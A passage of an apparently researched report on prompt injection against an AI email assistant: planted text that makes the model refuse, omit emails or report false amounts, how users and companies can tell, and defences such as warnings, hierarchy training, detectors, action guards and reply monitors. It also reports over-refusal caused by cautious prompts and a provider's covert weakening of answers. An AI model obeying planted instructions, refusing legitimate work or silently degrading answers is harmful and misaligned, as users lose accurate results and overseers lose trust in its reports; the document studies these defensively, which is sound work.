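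Someone who gets a false summary will therefore probably be happier than someone who gets a refusal, and will have less reason to open the emails. Nahar and colleagues also found that giving a reason made refusals more acceptable when they were rare but not when they were frequent. Most users would seldom see a scripted refusal, so they may accept one more readily if the attacker adds a plausible excuse. This is an extrapolation, because the reasons in the experiment all concerned missing or conflicting information and none was planted.

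### What would let a user tell

Anthropic's API labels only some refusals for developers. When a classifier stops a reply, the response has a separate field marking it as a refusal, with a category such as "cyber" and a short explanation. A request that fails an input check returns an error code. But when the model itself declines, the API returns ordinary text. A refusal scripted by instructions in a tool output is also ordinary text, so in the mail company's records it looks like the model's own judgment.

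The field is informative when it is present. Planted words can't set it, so a marked refusal isn't a scripted one. It may still be a provoked one, because the category says what kind of policy was involved but not which text set off the classifier. (The test string that Anthropic used to publish set the field as well.)

A company can narrow down the cause by combining the field with two other checks, the record of tool calls and a rerun without the suspicious email:

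| Cause | Refusal field | Record of tool calls | Without the suspicious email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model objects to the request | Absent | No error | Refusal remains |
| Model applies an operator's rule | Absent | No error | Refusal remains |
| Classifier objects to the request | Present | No error | Refusal remains |
| Classifier reacts to planted content | Present | No error | Refusal disappears |
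| Model reacts to planted content | Absent | No error | Refusal disappears |
| Model obeys a planted order | Absent | No error | Refusal disappears |
| Tool has failed | Absent | Error | Problem remains until someone fixes the tool |

These are the expected patterns, but replies vary, so a single rerun isn't conclusive. The rows for a model reacting to planted content and a model obeying a planted order are identical, so someone has to read the email to tell which happened. The company also has to check for refusals, because a classifier's refusal arrives as a successful response and a system that monitors only errors will miss it.

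The wording of a refusal is a weaker guide to its source. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of how chatbots handle political topics, sorts refusals into errors, canned sentences and generated text, and assumes that the first two come from a provider's moderation rules. That assumption is reasonable when a researcher types a question directly into a chatbot, but not when an assistant reads email from strangers, because text planted in an email can also make the assistant reply with a canned sentence.

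Users normally see neither the field nor the record, so they depend on what the developer's program shows them. In 2025, the field came with no category or explanation, and Anthropic told developers to write their own message for users. Developers can now show users an explanation, but some may prefer a friendly sentence that fits every case, which would leave users unable to tell the cases apart.

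Without such help, users can do little more than open the original emails or ask about fewer at a time. If the assistant summarizes the first six emails but refuses when the seventh is included, the seventh is the likely cause. This works for refusals because the user knows that something is missing. When a summary contains a false amount, the user has no sign that anything is wrong and would have to check every summary against its source, which defeats the purpose of having summaries.

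The assistant is in the best position to tell the user about an injection, as it did in Saxton's test. If a model detects an injection but doesn't report it, as happened with some of the models Fisher tested, the user misses the most useful clue. Google says Gemini in Workspace warns users when it finds security risks in their content. Gemini may also leave out the malicious part or not respond at all, so even a genuine non-answer can result from planted text. The warning matters most when Gemini leaves out an email, because the summary otherwise looks complete.

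### Refusing openly

Anthropic and OpenAI both want refusals to be recognizable, but neither requires a full explanation. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to be open about not helping, as a "transparent conscientious objector", but lets it keep its reasons to itself. If Claude does help, it should either do its best or make clear where it falls short, and not pass off a deliberately weaker answer as its best work. The blogger thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks this last rule is good for people too.

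OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec promises users a transparent experience in its own products. OpenAI encourages but doesn't require businesses that build on its models to follow the same principles, so the mail company may keep its rules secret. In August 2026, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to the Model Spec.

These norms allow an assistant to refuse with a bare "I can't help with that", which is easy to imitate. Requiring a reason would help somewhat. A planted instruction could supply a false reason, but the company, and sometimes the user, could check it against the published rules or the state of the mailbox. However, some reasons are worth withholding, because a detailed explanation can show people how to get around a safeguard. As a reasonable compromise, the assistant could say whether the problem is the request, the content it read or the tool,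 without giving the exact rule.

Anthropic itself was not fully open with users when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), the 319-page document released with the model disclosed a hidden limit on requests about building frontier AI models. When the system detected such a request, it was designed to weaken the answer without telling the user. For restricted cybersecurity and biology requests, it visibly switched the user to a less powerful model.

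Anthropic estimated that the hidden limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, or 300 requests in a million. Critics were less concerned with the number than with the principle that users should be told when a tool won't do what they ask. The policy analyst Dean Ball called the policy "secret sabotage", and several researchers who usually side with Anthropic on safety also objected.

Within about a day of the release, Anthropic apologized and said it would make the limit visible. Willison (2026) reproduces the company's explanation in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard for weak points, so making one robust takes time. It could aim a hidden one more narrowly and release it quickly, with few mistaken interventions. Under the new policy, flagged requests visibly go to an older model,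 Opus 4.8, and the API returns a reason. The company warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the system.

If users know that a provider secretly weakens some answers, they can suspect that any poor answer was weakened on purpose, even one spoiled by planted text, and they have no way to find out the cause. Anthropic's original argument left out this effect on users whose answers were not weakened, though it had some merit, since a narrow hidden limit might have inconvenienced fewer people than a broad visible one.

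A visible notice is also harder to fake than a refusal if the program displays it outside the model's reply. Planted text can make a model write a sentence that looks like an official notice, as Gemini did, but it can't make the program display one. This helps users only if they know where real notices appear.

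## Defences and what they leave open

A clear notice helps users only after an assistant has refused or left something out. A company can also try, at five points in the agent loop, to keep planted instructions from taking effect. Most research on these defences is about preventing harmful actions, so some of the defences don't protect the reply the user reads.

| Where the defense acts | What it does | Can it protect the wording of a reply? |
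|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Warns the model about tool outputs | Yes, if the model heeds the warning |
| Model | Trains or adjusts it to respect the hierarchy | Yes, if the training carries over to harmless-looking requests |
| Tool output | Blocks, trims or rewrites the text before the model reads it | Partly |
| Tool call | Blocks calls that the user's request doesn't justify | Only if the words go into a call |
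| Finished reply | Compares the reply with the instructions | Yes, but few studies test this |

### Warnings in the system prompt

The easiest defence to add is a few sentences in the system prompt. McCauley and colleagues compared no warning, a brief instruction to treat tool outputs as untrusted, and a detailed warning about prompt injection. Average resistance was 63.4%, 69.3% and 76.2% respectively, but the benefit varied greatly between models.

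| Model | No warning | Brief warning | Detailed warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, medium effort | 93.7% | 98.4% | 99.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B with reasoning | 84.2% | 95.4% | 99.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 52.1% | 51.3% | 68.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 31.6% | 31.1% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4.20 with reasoning | 31.0% | 63.7% | 88.9% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 5.4% | 5.1% | 5.5% |

Grok and Nova start out almost equal, but the detailed warning fixes most of Grok's failures and few of Nova's. Grok can evidently distinguish a tool output from a request, but often doesn't act on the difference unless told to. Its overall score of 61.2% is therefore a poor guide to how it would perform in a deployment with the warning or in one without it.

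For the best models, the detailed warning also protects the reply. The six categories count equally, so a model that averages 99.5% must resist at least 6 × 99.5 − 500 = 97.0% of format injections. GPT 5.4 and Gemma 4 31B both do so, although their format scores over all three levels were only about 87%.

Warnings also help against more elaborate injections. When the planted text was a request to set the user's task aside, Gemma 4 26B with reasoning resisted 45.7% of the time without a warning and 93.5% of the time with the detailed warning. Nova 2 Lite resisted only 17.9% of the time with the detailed warning.

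Telling agents to be careful in general, rather than warning them about where instructions come from, can backfire. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, Xiao (2026) planted a false notice of an urgent compliance hold in material that agents read for 51 legitimate tasks. The official records showed no such hold. With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 3 Flash completed the task without the notice but failed it with the notice in 9.8% of cases. When the prompt told it to put caution first, the figure was 86.3%. The same change in prompt raised the figure from 21.6% to 64.7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and from 27.5% to 41.2% for GPT-5.4.

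Gemini completed 96% of the clean tasks with either prompt, so a company that tested the cautious prompt only on clean documents would have noticed nothing wrong. In a test with seven tasks, DeepSeek always held back when a document explicitly warned about a legal hold, but never when the document stated the same facts plainly. The sample is very small, but it suggests the model was reacting to alarming language more than to the risk.

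Xiao's remedy is to tell the agent to check a warning against official records or the underlying content before it stops, and to label each piece of text by how much the agent should trust its source. Compared with a cautious prompt, this raised completion on 15 document tasks with false warnings from 13% to 100% for Gemini, from 27% to 100% for DeepSeek and from 33% to 73% for GPT-5.4. Most of that gain reversed damage done by the cautious prompt, because the three models had completed 100%, 80% and 67% of the tasks with the ordinary prompt. Xiao also supplied correct labels, which a real system would have to work out.

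The mail assistant could detect a fake error message by checking it against the record of tool calls, but it could not use this check to test a claim that an email is unreliable.

### Training models to respect the hierarchy

A model that has learned the hierarchy needs fewer reminders. OpenAI's IH-Challenge, which Guo and colleagues published in March 2026, is a set of training tasks for this purpose. Each task consists of a high-priority instruction, an empty slot for a conflicting message, and a short program that grades the reply. The instructions are deliberately easy, such as including a certain word, avoiding emoji or keeping a PIN secret, so that a failure reflects a mistake about authority and not a lack of skill. Training then proceeds as follows:

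1. A second model, without safety guardrails, writes a message meant to make the first one break the rule.
2. It tries the message on the current version of the first model, sees how the program graded the reply, and revises. It can do this a limited number of times.
3. The final message goes into the slot, and the first model writes several replies.
4. The program grades them, and training makes the successful kinds of reply more likely.

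The attacks therefore get harder as the model improves. A model could also score well without learning anything about authority. If many tasks involve protecting a password, it could pass them by refusing whenever a password appears. Guo and colleagues block this shortcut with tasks in which a request looks forbidden but is harmless. For instance, the system message might give a password and state that it isn't confidential, and a model that refuses to reveal it fails.

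To see what these tasks contributed, the researchers also trained a model without them:

| Training tasks | Respects the hierarchy | Avoids needless refusals | Helpfulness in safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 94.1% | 95.0% | 77.3% |
| Without the tasks against over-refusal | 95.7% | 83.1% | 61.3% |

The second model looks slightly better on the measure that most injection research reports, but its users would get more refusals, which some attackers want.

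Training on all the tasks raised GPT-5-Mini's average robustness over 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%. People who could refine their attacks broke the original model in 36.2% of tasks and the trained one in 11.7%, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained one. The trained model did slightly worse in ordinary use, as its win rate in chat comparisons with an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%.

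It is less clear how much this training helps with reply manipulation. On OpenAI's internal test of injections, the score rose from 44% to 100%, but those attacks are designed to cause harmful actions such as sending malicious emails. IH-Challenge does train models on emoji, disclaimers and data formats, which several format injections in IH-Benchmark also involve. But in training, a higher-priority message contains the rule, whereas a user who asks for a summary rarely gives one about emoji.

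Earlier training methods had a narrower aim. StruQ marks data with a special separator and trains the model not to follow instructions after it, and SecAlign trains the model to prefer replies that ignore an injection. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested both on Llama 3 8B. Both blocked every attack, but the share of tasks the model completed when there was no attack fell from 35.3% to 17.6% with StruQ and 23.5% with SecAlign. A later version of SecAlign raised Llama 3.3 70B's completion rate from 59.8% to 78.3%, largely because the training also taught the model to format its tool calls correctly. As the TopicAttack results showed, resistance learned this way can fail against an attack that changes the subject gradually.

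Researchers can also adjust a model while it runs. The method that Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, describe finds the parts of the model in which a lower-ranking instruction has more influence than a higher-ranking one on the first word of the reply. In those parts, the text at position t contributes an attention weight αₜ times a vector vₜ. The method multiplies each contribution by a factor mₜ:

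output = Σ αₜ (mₜvₜ),

where mₜ is above 1 for the higher-ranking instruction, below 1 for the conflicting one, and exactly 1 for everything else. In conflicts between system and user messages, this raised the share of replies that followed the system message from under 18% to as much as 92%.

The method acts directly on the reply and its influential opening words, which a scripted refusal exploits. But it needs access to the model's internals and a way to locate the conflicting instruction. In a mailbox, nobody knows in advance which sentence contains that instruction, and reducing the influence of all ten emails would presumably make the summary worse.

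### Filtering and rewriting tool outputs

Many companies prefer to screen what the model reads rather than change the model. They usually use a detector, a small classifier that scores each tool output and flags likely injections. The company then drops the flagged output or stops the task. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen detectors on harmless and injected tool outputs.

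False alarms were a serious problem for some of them. One widely used detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 30.1% of the harmless outputs in AgentDojo. Since a task involved about 3.5 outputs on average, one would expect at least one false alarm in roughly

1 − (1 − 0.301)³·⁵ ≈ 71%

of tasks, and the actual figure was 69.1%. Another detector, PIGuard, gave its highest possible injection score to a message confirming that a password had been updated.

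Detectors that do well on one kind of input can also do badly on another. With the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, PIGuard caught 95.1% of injections in the BIPIA benchmark but 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. The best detector on AgentDojo, Horizon-Labs, caught 82.2% there and 37.7% on BIPIA. All the injections in AgentDojo are meant to make the model take actions, while some in BIPIA change how it answers, for example by reversing the text. That may explain part of the difference in detection rates, but the two benchmarks also present their material differently, and Liu attributes most of the pattern to the form of the detectors' training data.

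Other filters try to keep the useful part of the output. In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026), the model states before each tool call what data it expects, in what format and within what limits. After the call, it extracts only that data. If the user wants to know the date of a meeting, the filter keeps the date and drops a planted sentence. This protects the reply as well as the agent's actions, as long as the answer is short and predictable.

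Summarising an email requires its whole text. Yu and colleagues mention this case and add a second module for it, which shows the text to the model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, the module removes the words that triggered the call. Otherwise, it treats the text as safe. A planted order to refuse, to answer in French or to report a false amount triggers no tool call, so the module would let it through.

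Together, the two modules stop nearly all attacks on actions, but they can also greatly reduce the share of tasks a model completes. When a planted instruction was disguised as an important message from the user, the attack success rate fell from 26.5% to 0.5% with gpt-oss-120b and from 29.8% to 0.1% with Qwen3-32B. Without any attack, the share of tasks Qwen completed fell from 83.5% to 45.4%.

Paraphrasing is a simpler defence. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that rewriting retrieved text before the agent reads it lowered attack success in three families of leading models without causing more needless refusals. A paraphrase can remove the exact wording that a scripted refusal relies on, but it can also keep a false claim intact. In the same study, a defence that halved attack success on one model sometimes did nothing for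 another.

Intent analysis comes closer to what the mail assistant needs. In *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis*, Kang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) have the model begin and end its private reasoning by listing the instructions it intends to follow. A program then looks for the source of each one. If an instruction came from a tool output, the program either asks the user to confirm it or hides the passage containing it and runs the model again. The model can then summarize the other nine emails and the rest of the seventh.

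Against attacks that another model refined after seeing the defense at work, the attack success rate with Qwen3-32B on AgentDojo fell from 72.3% to 9.2%. The share of tasks the agent completed under attack rose from 46.4% to 68.7%. The defense raised no false alarms and did not change performance without an attack.

The method doesn't depend on tool calls, so it could in principle catch an order to refuse or to add a disclaimer. But Kang and colleagues tested it only on agents' actions, and the model's lists of instructions were incomplete. The model followed 30.2% of all the instructions they checked, and it had failed to list more than a third of those it followed (10.9% of all instructions checked). These figures include users' own instructions, so the share for injections may differ. A false claim that contains no instruction would also never appear on the list.

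### Guarding actions

Some defenses ignore what the text looks like and check what the agent is about to do. AttriGuard, by He and colleagues, tests whether a tool call follows from the user's request or only from something the agent has read. Ideally, it would compare the probability of a call c in the real conversation H with its probability in a version H₀ where tool outputs supply facts but exert no pressure:

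effect of the tool outputs = log P(c | H) − log P(c | H₀).

Most providers don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard approximates the comparison. Another model rewrites the tool outputs to weaken any commands. For example, "Send a report" becomes "The text says someone should send a report." The agent then chooses its next step again using the rewritten outputs. If it chooses a similar call, AttriGuard allows the original call. Otherwise, AttriGuard blocks the original call and returns an empty result with a warning to carry on with the user's task.

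This defense reduced the success rate of four fixed attacks to zero on all the models He and colleagues tested. Attackers who knew about it and could refine their text succeeded in 6.6% of cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% for three rival defenses. All the successful attacks made the agent visit a particular website. The attackers had replaced the order to visit it with a hint that more information was available there, which an agent could reasonably follow up on the user's behalf.

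If the agent answers without calling a tool, AttriGuard returns the answer unchecked. Attacks that only change text are outside its stated aims, and He and colleagues removed such cases from their tests. AttriGuard and the second module of Yu and colleagues' defence are both triggered by tool calls, so neither can detect manipulation in the reply.

AttriGuard does check the summary if the user asks the assistant to post it to a Slack channel, because the summary is then part of a tool call. A false summary could therefore be checked when the assistant posts it but not when the assistant shows it to the user. Even the check on a posted summary might miss an added disclaimer, because it tolerates harmless differences in wording.

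CaMeL, a 2025 design from a team that includes some of AgentDojo's creators, is stricter. The model plans the task by writing a program from the user's request before any tool output is read. According to *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025), CaMeL keeps this control logic separate from untrusted text, and an interpreter enforces rules about where data may go. An email therefore can't add a step that forwards the user's mail to a stranger.

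A model still has to read the emails to summarize them, and CaMeL's program doesn't control what the summary says. Kang and colleagues similarly note that system-wide rules do little against misinformation or a phishing link in an email summary. CaMeL may do better against an email's instruction to skip a tool call, since the program can include the call before a model reads the email. This advantage disappears if the call depends on what the email says, such as whether it mentions a deadline.

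The separation also reduces task completion and slows the agent down. In the tests of He and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 38.0% of its tasks with CaMeL and no attack, compared with 57.6% without CaMeL, and a task under attack took about 165 seconds instead of 11. Small models have trouble writing the programs. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) found that the programs failed to run in up to 68% of attempts, depending on the model. Their alternative doesn't need the model to write any security rules. It guarantees that planted text can't add an action that changes something, or send anything to a recipient the user didn't name, but the guarantee doesn't cover replies shown on the user's screen.

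### Checking the finished reply

A check on the final answer has a chance to catch the manipulation. Guo and colleagues tested a monitor, a second copy of the model that reads the whole conversation and rates whether the reply respects the instruction hierarchy. The monitor reduced the share of tasks in which human attackers broke the newly trained GPT-5-Mini from 11.7% to 7.1%. Its sample instructions rank only system, developer and user messages, so an email provider would have to add tool outputs to the ranking.

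Adding safeguards doesn't always help. Against fixed attacks, most of those that Guo and colleagues tried worked well for the original model but helped the trained model little, and some made the trained model less robust and less capable. Planted text can also mislead a monitor that reads it, as it misled the model that checked TabooRAG's refusals.

The monitor also needs something useful to do when it finds a problem. If it blocks the reply and shows an error, the user still has no summary.

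### When stopping is what the attacker wants

An assistant that notices an injection and stops will prevent an attacker from stealing mail, but stopping is what the attacker wants if the goal is to prevent a summary. A security report may still count that case as a successful defence. According to *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), refusing everything may reduce attack success but violates task integrity if the agent no longer does what the user asked.

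The results of He and colleagues for Gemini 2.5 Flash show how large the difference can be. The attack figures are averages over four attacks:

| Defense | Attack success | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 57.6% | 42.7% |
| PIGuard | 0.9% | 34.8% | 13.2% |
| PromptArmor | 0.5% | 54.3% | 51.6% |
| AttriGuard | 0.0% | 67.4% | 52.3% |

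With PIGuard, the agent completed fewer than a third as many tasks under attack as it did with no defense at all. False alarms explain the drop to 34.8%. The further drop to 13.2% probably came largely from correct detections, because dropping an injected tool output also removes the data the user needs. PromptArmor asks a language model to cut out the planted instruction and keeps the rest, and it stopped slightly more attacks while preserving most of the agent's usefulness. (It is easier to fool if the attacker can keep trying, with a success rate of 29.5% in the test described above.)

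*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) found the same contrast on newly written attacks. PromptArmor and a simple classifier each let 7.5% of the attacks through, but the agent completed 90% of its tasks with PromptArmor and 40% with the classifier.

IH-Benchmark usually counts a refusal as resistance, unless the test requires an action or particular content. McCauley and colleagues therefore checked whether 10,000 replies that had resisted an injection also completed the task. The judge rated 79.0% as completing it fully and 16.8% as completing it substantially, while 0.95% hadn't attempted it. So most resistance in the benchmark doesn't come from refusing.

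For the user, the chance of a good answer is

Pr[resists] × Pr[completes the task | resists] = 69.6% × 79.0% ≈ 55%,

or about 67% if substantial completion is enough. This is only a rough estimate, since the two figures weight the tests differently. The 0.95% could also conceal a problem with scripted refusals in particular. If these made up about 600 of the 10,000 replies, roughly in line with their share of the scenarios, and all 95 unattempted tasks were among them, the model would have done nothing useful in about one in six. The true share is probably much lower, but the published figures don't rule this out.

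A better response is to ignore the planted instruction, finish the task and tell the user about it. The mail assistant would summarize all ten emails and add that the seventh contains an instruction for AI readers to refuse. A model did almost exactly this in Saxton's test with the council page.

Some situations call for stopping, such as an unexpected instruction to turn off a security setting. Even then, the assistant can usually hold back the risky step and complete the rest, as AttriGuard does when it blocks a call and tells the agent to continue. If the assistant is summarising ten emails and can't safely use the seventh, it can summarise the other nine and say which one it left out, so the sender only blocks the summary of their own message.

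A sensible limit to aim for is that instructions in an email can at most keep that email out of the assistant's reply, since the sender could have achieved the same by not writing. This works less well for shared pages. If a stranger plants an instruction in a comment, leaving out the whole page also removes the site owner's content. The assistant would do better to leave out only the comment.

A company could enforce the limit by summarizing each email in a separate run and then combining the summaries. An order in the seventh email would then reach only the run that reads it, unless that run's summary carried the order into the final step. This approach would cost more and could miss connections between emails. None of the studies above tests it.

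### Refusals in automated pipelines

When no person reads the reply, the software needs a rule for handling refusals. A malware scanner has to treat a refusal as no result, because a refusal is no evidence of whether the file is safe.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a scanner catches 95% of the malicious files it finishes reading, but 30% of malicious files contain text that makes it refuse. If a refusal counts as a clean result, the scanner misses

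30% + 70% × 5% = 33.5%

of malicious files. If refused files go to a second check that catches 90% of them, the total falls to

30% × 10% + 70% × 5% = 6.5%.

The second check should be a conventional scanner or a person, because text that makes one language model refuse may make others refuse too, as TabooRAG's documents often did.

The software also has to recognize that it has no result. Since searching for typical refusal phrases is unreliable, it is safer to require evidence that the model did the work:

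1. The program asks for a fixed form, such as a verdict and findings for every file in the package.
2. If the reply is a refusal, breaks off early or leaves out a file, the program records "no result" and holds the package back.
3. It runs the scan again in a fresh conversation, one file at a time, to find the file that causes the problem.
4. It sends that file to the second check and keeps the model's results for the others.

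The mail company could use the same approach by requiring one entry per email. If ten emails go in and the assistant returns a single sentence, the program can detect the problem before the user sees the reply. It could then rerun the request without the seventh email and report the omission in a notice outside the model's reply.

Requiring the model to fill in a result for every item exposes refusals and omissions, but the results can still be false. A malicious package can contain an instruction to report it as clean, and an email can supply the wrong amount for an invoice. To catch a false result, the company has to compare it with the original or with an independent check.
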